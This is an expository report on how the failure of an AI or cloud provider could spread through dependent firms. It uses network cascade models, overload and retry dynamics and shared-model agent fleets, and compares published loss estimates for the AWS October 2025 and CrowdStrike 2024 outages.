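A network model represents each firm, machine or power station as a node, and each connection between two nodes as a link. Nodes that can reach each other along links form a cluster. In a large network with enough links, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a sizeable share of all the nodes. Physicists often assume that a node works only while it belongs to this component. The assumption is reasonable for a telephone exchange, which is of little use once it is cut off from most other exchanges.

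*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews how much random damage a network can take. If links join nodes at random, the network keeps a giant component as long as the surviving fraction of nodes is above 1 divided by the average number of links per node. With four links per node, the threshold is 25%. At that threshold, each surviving node leads on average to 4 × 25% = 1 further survivor, and below it the trail of connected nodes soon ends. The giant component shrinks gradually as the surviving fraction falls towards 25%, rather than collapsing suddenly at that point.

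### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of mutual dependence comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and that node depends on it in return. A could be a set of power stations, and B the computers that control them. The failure unfolds in steps:

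1. Some of A's nodes fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The damage splits A into clusters. Every node outside A's giant component stops, and so does its partner in B.
3. B's links run between different pairs, so these new losses cut off other nodes in B. They stop, along with their partners in A.
4. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

Suppose that each network has four links per node and the initial failure leaves 60% of the nodes working. According to the model's equations, 53% of nodes still work after the first round, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. The decline then slows, and 27% still work after ten rounds. An operator who saw only the middle rounds might well think the worst was over, but no nodes work by the fifteenth round.

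For random networks, the final result has a compact form. Let k be the average number of links, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and g the chance that a surviving node stays connected within one network. Then:

- for a single network, g = 1 − e^(−kpg), and the working share is pg;
- for two interdependent networks, g = 1 − e^(−kpg²), and the working share is pg².

The square appears because a node has to stay connected in both networks. The table solves these equations for four links per node.

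| Nodes surviving the initial failure | Working in a single network | Working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 24% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold for two networks is 2.4554 ÷ k, where k is the average number of links per node, or about 61% when k is four. Just above the threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just below it none do.

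Highly connected nodes, or hubs, hold a single network together when other nodes fail at random. But in interdependent networks, a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in another network and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues therefore found that, for the same average number of links per node, interdependent networks are more fragile when the number of links varies more widely between nodes.

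The standard illustration is Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues show a run of the model on a map of the real grid, with each server depending on the nearest power station. In this run, a single failed power station disables four control servers, which isolates three more, and so on until more than half the system is down. The simulation doesn't show which servers actually lost power that night.

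### Weaker coupling and other shapes

Real networks are rarely so dependent on each other. A control server may have an emergency generator, for example. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks that only partly depend on each other and finds that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual. If all of network B depends on network A, and both have the same average number of links, the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual when the share of A that depends on B falls below about 21%. B's giant component then shrinks smoothly to nothing. Failures still pass back and forth, but a small extra shock no longer destroys a large working network.

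The same equations cover one-way dependence, in which B depends on A but A doesn't depend on B. With four links per node, B loses its giant component once fewer than about 40% of A's nodes survive. The threshold rises to about 46% when 21% of A depends on B, and to 61% when all of A does.

These numbers are for networks with random links. On a square grid, each node also has four links, but only to its neighbours. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) gives thresholds of 59% for one grid and 83% for two fully coupled grids, compared with 25% and 61% for random networks. Any coupling between two grids makes the collapse abrupt. An analyst who knows the average number of links but not their layout can therefore misjudge both the threshold and whether the collapse will be abrupt.

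### Does the provider depend on its customers?

The bicycle shop with the AI assistant loses half its output if the model stops, but if the shop closes for a day, the model keeps running and its provider loses only a few dollars of sales. Nearly all direct dependence on AI providers is one-way like this, so failures don't pass back and forth. The shop also doesn't need to belong to a giant cluster of other shops to sell bicycle parts. An outage that stops many such firms is therefore a common-cause failure, even where the dependence is hidden.

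A loop could form if a company that keeps the model running needs the model to do so. Cloud companies are obvious candidates because they host AI models and now sell agents that repair cloud systems. AWS says its DevOps Agent handles incidents from detection to recovery. The agent runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). A failure of Bedrock could therefore disable a tool that engineers would normally use to find the fault.

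AWS reports that an engineering team in Amazon's advertising business already uses the agent as its main investigation tool, and that the team's average time to fix a problem has fallen by 33%. If losing the agent undid that gain, repairs would take about 1.5 times as long (1 ÷ 0.67), and a three-hour outage would last about four and a half hours. But the advertising business is a customer of AWS, so its reliance on the agent does not show that the engineers who repair Bedrock also depend on it.

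Anthropic provides better evidence, which suggests that repairing Claude depends partly on Claude. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running, describes using it to search logs faster than any person could. People still run the response to incidents, and the speaker's biography mentions the "unenviable task of having to fix Claude without Claude". Anthropic relies more heavily on Claude in the system that tests and releases its code. Claude is the first responder to failures in that system and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, according to Anthropic's *Claude on call*. Engineers review and approve the fixes. During an outage, an engineer might therefore have to send a repair for Claude through a release system whose usual first responder is also down.

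A loop of this kind mainly makes an outage longer, so it increases h in the direct loss formula rather than adding firms to the list. The loop could also get worse over time if, as Palcuie worries, engineers who leave the easy incidents to AI become less ready for the ones it can't fix. A regulator could test for this by asking each provider to repair a simulated fault without using its own models.

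Loops through physical infrastructure are more speculative. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of AI systems that control the water supply used to cool the data centres that AI runs on. That would be true mutual dependence, so the two-network model would be a reasonable starting point. The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such loops are or what they would cost.

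### When firms can survive losing one supplier

Software companies are the most plausible exception to one-way dependence because they buy tools from each other. Threshold models represent companies that can work around losing one tool but not several at once.

In the model that Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, introduced, a node changes state once a set fraction of its neighbours have done so. Here, changing state means failing. A single initial failure can spread widely only if enough nodes are so fragile that one failed neighbour is enough to stop them, and if those fragile nodes are linked to each other. If every node stops when 20% of its neighbours have failed, the fragile nodes are those with at most five neighbours. For random links, large cascades are possible when

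z × (share of nodes with at most K − 2 links) > 1

where z is the average number of links and K is the largest number of neighbours a fragile node can have. With z = 4 and K = 5, the left side is 4 × 43% = 1.7, so one failure can occasionally bring down much of the network. If nodes can instead withstand anything short of 25%, K falls to 4 and the result is 4 × 24% = 0.95, which rules out such cascades. Small errors in a firm's tolerance can therefore reverse the prediction.

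Extra links can also make the system safer. With the 20% tolerance and six links per node, the result is 0.91, because each neighbour matters less. This qualifies Kolt and colleagues' argument that more interconnected AI systems are more exposed to spreading failures. Cascades in a well-connected network are still possible, and although rare, they are very large and hard to anticipate. The protection also weakens when firms differ a lot. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) shows that, for some mixtures of tolerances, the fragile nodes can keep a cascade going however many links the network has.

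For an AI outage, a bigger problem is that the condition Watts derived assumes a tiny initial shock, around a thousandth of the system or less. A provider's failure may hit a large fraction of firms at once. Suppose that each software company relies on four others, chosen at random, and stops when at least two of the four have stopped. One failure can't spread at all, since no company stops because of a single supplier. But with f as the fraction of companies that have stopped and f₀ as the fraction that the provider stops directly, the final result solves

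f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (chance that at least two of four suppliers have stopped)

A network that passes the test for small shocks can still collapse after a moderate one. If the outage directly stops 5% of companies, the total share stopped levels off just below 10%, but if it directly stops 6%, every company eventually stops.

This example exaggerates the danger of a short outage. It assumes that the companies have no stocks of finished work and no alternative tools, and that the failure has unlimited time to spread. If each round takes a day, a three-hour outage ends before the second round begins.

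### When the backup is too small

Failures can also spread between providers that don't depend on each other, because customers move their work. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built the standard model of this process. Traffic between every pair of nodes follows the shortest path, and each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin, α:

Capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

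When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node pushed above capacity also fails, which moves more traffic. In simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with a few heavily loaded hubs and a 20% margin of spare capacity, removing one of the busiest nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little. In a network where every node had three links, neither type of removal caused a cascade, even with a margin of only 5%.

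The lesson about uneven loads applies to AI, but the shortest-path routing rule doesn't. Customers of a failed provider go to whichever of its few rivals they have an account with, so a simple capacity calculation is more useful.

Suppose providers A, B and C carry 45%, 35% and 20% of all AI traffic, and each has spare capacity equal to 15% of its own load. If A fails, B can take on another 5.25% of all traffic and C another 3%, so together they can absorb 8.25 of A's 45 percentage points.

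| Provider that fails | Traffic looking for a new provider | Spare capacity elsewhere | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 8.25 | 18% |
| B | 35 | 9.75 | 28% |
| C | 20 | 12 | 60% |

B and C would need spare capacity equal to 82% of their normal loads to absorb all of A's traffic. No provider is likely to keep nearly half of its chips idle in case a rival has an outage.

The result depends on the time of day. If the 15% margin applies at the busiest hour, B and C can together carry 63.25 units at any hour, which is enough to serve everyone whenever total traffic is below about 63% of its peak. The same failure could therefore be almost harmless at night and severe at 10 a.m. in New York.

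A firm can't discover this limit by testing its own backup. A bank that switches to B on a quiet Sunday will find that everything works, and so will any other customer of A that tests alone. If 10% of A's traffic has a working backup, B and C can carry all of that traffic, but if 25% does, they can carry only 73% of it, even when it is split perfectly between them. Further preparation then changes which customers get the spare capacity, but not how much work is saved.

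Overload raises s in the loss formula. Suppose the industry with the $900,000 loss in the earlier example relied on failover to cut its impairment share from 40% to 20%. If all of A's customers try to switch and there is spare capacity for only 18% of the work that could move, the share falls only to about 36%, and the loss is about $1.6 million.

### Retries and rationing

Programs often repeat a failed request automatically, which can make an overload much worse. In the three-provider example, suppose all of A's customers turn to B and C, which now face 100 units of demand with capacity for only 63.25. Suppose also that rejecting a request uses a tenth of the capacity needed to answer it, since the provider still has to receive the request and check the account.

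| Requests sent, including retries | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| 100 | 59 |
| 200 | 48 |
| 300 | 37 |

If nobody had switched, B and C would have answered their usual 55. Once retries push the number of requests above about 138, they answer fewer than 55, so switching does more harm than good and B's and C's own customers get worse service. The usual remedy is to make programs wait longer after each failure and give up after a few attempts. The waits also need some randomness, or thousands of programs will retry in the same second.

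Real overloads can also start inside a provider. To answer a long conversation quickly, a provider stores the results of processing its earlier parts. Palcuie describes a recurring type of incident in which Claude's systems lose these results and have to process many prompts again. Requests roughly double when the errors appear. When Palcuie asks Claude about a graph of such an incident, it repeatedly concludes that demand rose and more servers are needed, although losing the stored results caused the extra load.

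People can make the same mistake, so a surge of requests at ChatGPT on 3 September 2026 would not by itself prove that customers had arrived from Claude. Customers who do switch may take more computation to serve than regular ones, because the new provider has no stored results for their conversations and has to process each history from the start. Estimates of spare capacity based on ordinary traffic are therefore probably too high.

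Rationing can prevent more loss than additional retries can. B and C could serve their own customers first and admit 8.25 units of A's traffic, rejecting the rest with as little processing as possible. The loss prevented depends heavily on which units they admit. If a tenth of A's traffic accounts for half of the potential loss, admitting that tenth first prevents half the loss and leaves room for other requests, whereas admitting requests at random prevents about 18%.

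Provider B can't prioritise urgent requests because it can't tell which ones are urgent, and firms will all call theirs urgent if there is no charge for doing so. A provider could sell reserved capacity in advance, which would make firms reveal what access is worth to them, but a hedge fund may then outbid a hospital. A regulator that already collects records of critical uses could agree a priority list with providers before an outage.

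### Fleets of agents that share a model

Recent work on AI agents combines common-cause failure with contagion in one framework. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, model a large fleet of agents built on the same foundation model. Each agent has faults of its own, which average out across the fleet, and a fault in the shared model, which doesn't. For a large fleet, the average loss per agent in the worst days is

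M × p ÷ t + μ

Here M is the loss per agent when the shared model fails, p is the daily chance of that failure, t is the fraction of days counted as the worst, and μ is the average loss from agents' own faults. The formula holds when p is no larger than t. If M is $1,000, p is 1% and μ is $5, an average day costs $15 per agent, and the worst 5% of days cost an average of $205 per agent. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the $205.

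However, this measure may not show the benefit of using more than one model. If half the agents move to a second model that fails independently, the average loss over the worst 5% of days is still $205, because the days when either model fails all fall within that 5%. Over the worst 1% of days, the average loss drops from $1,005 to $510. A regulator concerned about rare, severe outages should therefore use the worst 1%.

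Agents can also affect each other. If each agent's losses grow by half of the average loss among the others, the fleet's total doubles. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that losses can become correlated even among agents that share no model, if they all defer more to one another under stress. The early evidence they cite is mildly reassuring. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models were less likely than human professionals to ignore their own information and follow others.

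Most of the framework concerns agents that do something harmful, whereas an outage stops them from doing anything. An agent with no model to call can't pass bad instructions to the next one, as a compromised agent can, but it can still hold up others that are waiting for its output. The economists treat an unintentional failure such as a bad update as mainly a common shock, which supports treating a provider outage as common-cause failure first. The framework gives good reasons to measure shared dependence, but it doesn't estimate what an outage costs. Its numbers are illustrative, and the economists leave fitting the model to real deployments for later work.

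### How missing links change the forecast

Network models need a list of links, and the error from missing one depends on which one it is. Suppose three of ten firms buy from the provider directly, and one of those three is a software company that supplies six of the remaining seven. If the failure spreads along all nine links, nine firms stop. An analyst who misses only the link between the software company and one of its customers predicts that eight will stop, but missing only the link between the provider and the software company reduces the prediction to two.

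Larger networks can show a tipping point. In the contagion model that Nagaraj and Lee use, the share S of a random network that a large outbreak reaches solves

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

where β is the average number of links multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses each one. With four links and a 40% chance, β is 1.6. The table shows what an analyst would predict from a map that misses links at random.

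| Links on the map | β | Predicted size of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 64% of nodes |
| 90% | 1.44 | 54% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.8 | none |

Omitting a quarter of the links from the network halves the forecast, and omitting half of them makes the forecast show no danger. The widest public map of AI supply relationships may omit well over half of them.

In the interdependent-network model, the same gap causes the opposite error, because links there hold the network together. If the analyst finds only two of every four links, the threshold for two networks becomes 2.4554 ÷ 2, or 123% of nodes. The model would then imply that both networks had collapsed before anything failed. Before correcting for missing links, an analyst has to know whether each link carries support or failure, because that determines whether to raise or lower the result.

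Nagaraj and Lee propose comparing a bottom-up estimate, built from known links, with a top-down one, based on observable conditions, and treating any disagreement as a sign of an unmodelled channel. For AI, records of which products reported trouble during past provider outages can test the whole map of links as well as reveal individual ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from hidden dependence and how much from chance.

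### From failed nodes to lost money

A threshold such as 61% describes the share of nodes that stay connected in an idealised, infinitely large network. Real networks have less sharp thresholds. If each of 100 nodes has a 61% chance of surviving, the number of survivors typically varies by about five either way, which is enough to put the network above or below the threshold. The idea of a critical fraction hardly applies when there are only three AI providers.

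Counting failed nodes, like counting AI users, also gives large and small losses the same weight. *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk* (Pal, Duan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using both the range of losses at individual firms and the number of firms hit to set bounds on an insurer's total loss. It links the number of firms hit to the shape of the supply network.

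Models that track companies' money can predict much less spread than models that track only their connections. In *Are cyber-blackouts in service networks likely?*, Pal, Psounis and colleagues (2018) gave each company in a service network some wealth, a direct loss from an attack and claims owed to other companies. A company passes on losses only when it can't pay those claims. If a software company has $20 million, loses $2 million itself and owes customers $5 million, it pays in full and passes on no losses. For a wide range of networks and losses, the links between companies mostly added little to the direct losses, partly because companies differ in wealth.

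This is good evidence against assuming that every large cyber loss starts a chain of bankruptcies, but weaker evidence about losses from stopped work. A shop whose order system is down loses sales even if its supplier can afford to compensate it later, so the analyst still has to enter that loss at the start.

A network result affects the loss estimate only if it changes a term in the direct loss formula. If a search for missing links raises the dependent share in the $900,000 example from 30% to 35%, the loss rises to $1.05 million. If a repair loop also lengthens the outage by 50%, the loss is about $1.6 million, assuming firms can still make up half of the work.

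## What cloud outage loss estimates show

Cloud outages are the closest precedent for the failure of an AI provider, because many unrelated firms lose the same supplier at once. Most public estimates of their cost come from companies that sell insurance or the models insurers use. The estimates follow nearly the same steps as the direct loss formula but measure different kinds of loss, and hardly any have been compared with what happened afterwards.

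### How a commercial loss model works

*Cloud Down* (Lloyd's, 2018) estimates what US businesses would lose if one cloud provider failed completely. The report, by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and AIR Worldwide, which models catastrophes for insurers, describes its model in unusual detail.

The model first matched firms to cloud providers. AIR had records of nearly 12.4 million US businesses. For some of them, the security company BitSight had identified the provider from domain records, web pages and job advertisements. For the rest, the model used each provider's market share among firms of the same industry and size. Newer models also match firms to a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area, because providers build their regions to fail separately.

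Estimates based on market shares can be badly wrong for a small group of firms. The DNS company Dyn had about 4% of its market, so a sample of 100 companies would contain four Dyn customers on average. When AIR's researchers drew many samples, only about 20% contained exactly four, and another 20% contained six or more. Over the whole US market, using market shares for every firm changed estimated insured losses by only 7% to 10% on average. This difference may understate the error, because the estimate with better data also used market shares wherever a firm's provider was unknown.

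The next step is to assign each firm a loss for every day without the cloud:

Loss per day = daily revenue × share of revenue from online orders × gross profit ratio

The gross profit ratio is the fraction of revenue left after subtracting costs that fall when sales fall. At the bicycle shop it is 30%, because daily sales are $20,000 and parts and couriers cost $14,000. The shop sells only online, so a cloud failure that closed its website would cost it $6,000 a day. But the model has no data on each firm's online share of sales, so it uses an industry average. For retail this was 6.4%, which gives a loss of $384 a day. The average may be right for retail as a whole and still be far too low for a provider whose customers are mostly online shops.

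Manufacturing has the highest online share, 60.9%, because the US Census Bureau counts orders that arrive by email or through automated links between companies. As a result, manufacturers bear 58% of the loss in the model when the largest provider fails for three to six days, while finance and insurance bear 3%. This ranking is doubtful because a factory that can't receive new orders can often keep working on old ones, and the model allows for only 12 hours of that.

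Losses also depend on how quickly a company recovers. In an example from Lloyd's, a company starts using a backup plan after two days, which cuts its daily losses by 40%. It gets its cloud service back after five days and needs one more day to return to normal. If the company loses $100,000 a day at first, it loses $200,000 in the first two days, $180,000 in the next three and $30,000 on the last day, when its losses fall steadily to zero, for a total of $410,000.

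The last step applies insurance terms. Suppose this company has a policy with a 12-hour waiting period, during which the insurer pays nothing, and a limit of $250,000. The waiting period removes $50,000 from the claim, and the limit then cuts it from $360,000 to $250,000. Most firms have no such policy. In the model, 1.9% of the smallest manufacturers have cyber insurance, compared with 55% of the largest health care companies. Insured losses are therefore only about 19% of the total when the largest provider fails for three to six days.

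The assumptions about recovery have a large effect on the estimated losses from short outages. After cloud service returns, companies in the model take one to seven days to get back to normal, with an average of 2.7 days. Before allowing for backup plans and manufacturers' stocks, nearly two-thirds of the loss from an outage of half a day to a day therefore comes after service has returned. For the same reason, $3.0 billion of the $5.9 billion loss is still insurable with a 24-hour waiting period, although the outage itself never lasts more than 24 hours.

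### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

The best recent case began in us-east-1, the Amazon Web Services region in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program that manages network addresses fell out of sync and left a blank address record for DynamoDB, a database service. Customers and many of AWS's own systems could not connect to it from 2:48 to 5:40 a.m. New York time. The system that starts new servers relied on DynamoDB and did not recover when DynamoDB did, so customers had trouble adding servers until the afternoon. Servers already running stayed healthy throughout. AWS puts the end of the event at 5:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began.

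Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, divides the event into two phases. Core services were largely unavailable to most customers in the region during the first phase, which lasted 2 hours 36 minutes while most Americans were asleep. The second phase was milder and lasted 7.5 hours. Customers mainly had trouble adding servers, but this was during the morning peak, when transport, trading and logistics companies needed extra capacity. A company with a fixed number of servers may have noticed no problems after the first phase.

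Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) puts the financial loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. It doesn't give the number of companies, the hours each one lost or the loss per hour, so outsiders can't tell which assumption affects the estimate most. It reports that about 30% of the more than 7,000 technology suppliers Parametrix monitors had some disruption.

Some of those disruptions were probably unrelated to AWS. In an earlier analysis, Parametrix found that about 300 of some 6,000 suppliers (5%) reported trouble on an ordinary workday. If products failed at that rate, matching their failures to AI outages would be a less reliable way to detect hidden dependence than the earlier 1% example suggested. Of 10,000 products, about 500 would match one outage by chance, 25 would match two and one would match three.

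Three days after the outage, CyberCube (2025), which sells risk models to insurers, published a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses worldwide. It expected losses to be near the low end of that range, because AWS would probably reimburse customers and some companies would not bother to claim for such a short outage. It thought the outage had probably affected nearly 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones.

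### Why the two AWS figures can't be compared

The ranges from Parametrix and CyberCube overlap, but they estimate different losses. Parametrix estimated what US companies lost, whether or not they were insured, while CyberCube estimated what insurers around the world would pay. If insurers paid CyberCube's figure of $581 million, that would be about 90% of Parametrix's highest figure for all US losses. This is hard to believe, even with foreign claims included, because Parametrix has said that insurers typically cover 10% to 20% of such losses, which would be $50 million to $130 million here.

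The insured loss depends heavily on how the policy counts hours. Waiting periods commonly range from 6 to 12 hours, according to Claims Journal (2025), which also mentions reports of outages lasting up to 18 hours. The table shows how many hours a policy would cover under four ways of measuring the same outage.

| How the length is measured | Length | Hours covered after an 8-hour wait | Hours covered after a 12-hour wait |
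|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix's first phase only | 2.6 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Both phases added together | 10.1 hours | 2.1 | 0 |
| AWS's start and end times | 14.5 hours | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Upper figure reported by Claims Journal | 18 hours | 10 | 6 |

Parametrix had to make this choice for its own customers. Its policies for us-east-1 typically have waiting periods of three hours or longer, so many would have paid nothing for the first phase alone. The company added the periods of downtime together and paid, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs*.

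A customer's downtime can also differ from the provider's. The rating company Moody's studied more than 570 service providers affected by the outage (reported in Zywave, 2025). Moody's found that 38% were running again within five hours, 59% within eight and 79% within 12, while a few took more than 24. If recoveries were spread evenly between those times and the slowest 21% took 12 to 24 hours, the average was about eight hours. An estimate that assumed every customer was down for AWS's full 14.5 hours would be about 80% too high. Moody's also warned that hours of downtime aren't necessarily hours of lost revenue.

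These observations are a rare test of an assumed recovery curve. In the shortest Lloyd's scenario, which lasts 12 to 24 hours, no company regains its cloud service in the first 12 hours. In the real outage, almost four-fifths of the companies that Moody's studied regained service in that time. One regional outage can't show how quickly companies would recover if a whole provider failed, but it suggests that the curve assumes recovery starts too late.

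Little claims data has been published since then. In December 2025, Parametrix announced that it had paid its clients' claims, but FF News' *Parametrix Policyholders’ AWS Outage Claims Already Paid* gives no total. In July 2026, an industry source told S&P Global that cyber claims were "relatively benign", at least in the UK, but did not single out AWS. There seems to be no market-wide claims total for the outage, so neither range has been checked against one.

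Both companies had a commercial interest in their conclusions. Parametrix ends its account by arguing that ordinary cyber policies fail in short outages and that policies like its own, which pay a pre-agreed sum, work better. A large loss with little insurance cover supports that argument. CyberCube's customers are insurers, and it reassured them in its announcement that they had already modelled and priced this type of event. It also said the outage would add a low- to mid-single-digit percentage to insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Premiums were nearly $15 billion in 2025, so one percentage point is about $150 million. The predicted increase therefore fits the middle and top of CyberCube's range better than the low end, where it expected the result to fall.

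### CrowdStrike and the claims that did not arrive

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated a direct loss of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It found disruptions at 124 of them, about a quarter. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes this loss as lost revenue plus increased expenses. The average loss per affected company was $44 million, ranging by industry from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

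The CrowdStrike loss estimate is about ten times Parametrix's estimate for the AWS outage, even though it covers only the largest companies. One reason for the difference is that many computers needed repair at the customer's end. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers recovered more slowly than those using the cloud. The losses also fell on different industries. Hospitals and other health companies lost the most in the CrowdStrike outage, $1.94 billion, but Parametrix had found them less exposed to failures at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Parametrix warned insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike outage alone to model cloud failures.

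Several companies forecast how much insurers would pay:

| Forecaster | Forecast insured loss |
|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | $300 million to $1 billion |

The broker Guy Carpenter gave a lower range because the outage had affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance and a fix came quickly, according to Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024). Even this range may have been too high. Araullo's *Cyber reinsurance market expands amid new capacity and competition* cites a review by the broker Lockton Re, which found that few claims arrived and that insurers lost less than the early estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion. A year after the outage, industry sources described its financial impact as negligible in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage,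 one year on*.

If insurers paid less than $400 million, Parametrix's lowest forecast was at least 35% too high, and insurers covered less than 7.4% of the $5.4 billion, not the 10% to 20% that Parametrix had assumed. A share below 7.4% would put insured US losses from the AWS outage at less than $48 million, which supports the bottom of CyberCube's range.

The missing insurance claims don't show that the $5.4 billion estimate was wrong, because large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and many stoppages end before the insurance waiting period does. Later evidence has therefore tested only the forecast of insurance payments. The loss to the economy, which matters more to a regulator, remains unchecked even for the CrowdStrike outage.

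### Scenarios for a longer failure

In the Lloyd's model, the central estimate of losses from a three-to-six-day cloud failure in the United States is $6.9 billion if the third-largest provider fails and $14.7 billion if the largest does. The gap between these figures reflects the difference between the two companies, not the uncertainty in either estimate. The 95% range for the largest provider is $11.3 billion to $19.0 billion, which excludes uncertainty about the industry averages for online orders.

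The scenario has no close precedent. Lloyd's examined 74 outages at four cloud companies between 2009 and 2015. Twelve lasted at least half a day, and five of those at least a day and a half. The longest, at AWS in 2011, lasted three and a half days. Only two of the 74 affected every region of a provider, as the scenario assumes, and both ended within half a day.

In its shortest scenario, where the largest provider fails for half a day to a day, the Lloyd's model gives a loss of $5.9 billion, nine to 12 times Parametrix's figure for the AWS outage of October 2025. This isn't a fair test of the model, because the real outage was partial, centred on one region and worst at night. But it shows how much an analyst could overestimate the loss by simply looking up "AWS, 14 hours" in the Lloyd's results. Estimates from other methods differ even more. Eling and colleagues' input-output estimate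 for a prolonged cloud outage was only $0.54–1.26 billion, while a 2017 Lloyd's estimate, cited in Actuarial Review, was $15–121 billion worldwide.

In July 2026, Parametrix and the Cyber Monitoring Centre published a study of Britain's exposure to cloud outages. Parametrix's *The Cost of Downtime* puts the loss from a 24-hour failure of AWS's Dublin region at about £1 billion, excluding losses at downstream firms. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages*, similar failures of other major AWS and Azure regions would cost UK companies £650 million or more in direct revenue. Will Mayes, who runs the Centre, expects actual losses to be significantly higher once they include those of cloud users' customers.

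Because these are revenue figures, they already include money the affected firms would have paid their suppliers. They exclude what other businesses fail to produce when a cloud user can't serve them. They may also count some revenue twice where one cloud-dependent firm sells to another.

The study shows why firms have to be weighted by size. Only 11% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but they earn 64% of all revenue. According to Parametrix's summary, more than 60% of all UK organisations are cloud dependent, but that figure appears to be the share of revenue rather than of organisations. The study also found manufacturing less exposed than most industries, the opposite of the Lloyd's ranking.

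### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Event | Duration | Place | Type of loss | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix: $500–650 million | real, AWS, October 2025 | 2.6 hours, then 7.5 hours of partial failure | US companies | financial loss | companies elsewhere |
| CyberCube: $38–581 million | the same | 15–16 hours | worldwide | insured loss | uninsured losses |
| Parametrix: $5.4 billion | real, CrowdStrike, July 2024 | hours for most systems | Fortune 500 | lost revenue and extra costs | Microsoft, smaller firms, ripple effects |
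| Lloyd's: $6.9–14.7 billion | hypothetical, all regions of one provider | 3–6 days | US businesses | lost gross profit | liability, data breaches, the provider's own losses |
| Parametrix and the Centre: £1 billion | hypothetical, AWS's Dublin region | 24 hours | UK organisations | direct revenue | downstream firms |

The first three rows are estimates for real events, but they come from models, since nobody added up what each firm lost. The CyberCube figure was also a forecast of claims that insurers had not yet received. The last two rows describe hypothetical events. No two rows share the same event, place and type of loss, so an average of them would be meaningless.

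### Shared suppliers of large financial firms

In a November 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper, Chang and colleagues used CyberCube's data and model to study rare, severe failures in the financial industry. They covered the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial firms, such as asset managers. They identified about 200 technology suppliers whose failure could hurt many of these firms at once. AWS, Azure, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Microsoft's email service each had links to at least 95 firms in both groups.

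The economists call the shared suppliers a "hidden cyber fault line". About 55% of them had both weak security and high exposure to attack, compared with 27% of the banks and 42% of the other firms.

They then ran CyberCube's model up to 50,000 times for each of 24 disasters. The table shows the results for one of the worst, a destructive malware attack on a cloud provider.

| Simulated loss | 100 largest banks | 100 largest other financial firms |
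|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 90th percentile | $5.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 99.9th percentile | $43.5 billion | $80.6 billion |
| 99.9th percentile, as a share of annual revenue | 5.1% | 3.8% |

For the banks, the 99.9th percentile loss is more than 200 times the median, so a single "expected loss" would be of little use for estimating either an ordinary case or an extreme one. In most of the scenarios, business interruption caused most of the loss.

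The paper also reports that losses from catastrophic events could be about 60 times those from routine incidents. For banks, it adds the 99.9th percentile losses from the six worst scenarios, $231 billion in all, and divides by $3.5 billion for routine incidents. Losses would reach that total only if all six disasters happened together, each at that extreme. Losses from the cloud attack alone are about 13 times the routine figure. Even this comparison may be unfair, because the $3.5 billion is for a bad year, while the cloud figures seem to assume that the attack happens.

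The loss estimates are too low in one respect, because the simulations leave out spillovers such as losses at a bank's trading partners or sharp swings in the markets. Chang and colleagues consider these spillovers possible and in some cases likely. The researchers also could not observe how well each firm had prepared, and CyberCube's software sometimes matches a company to the wrong data.

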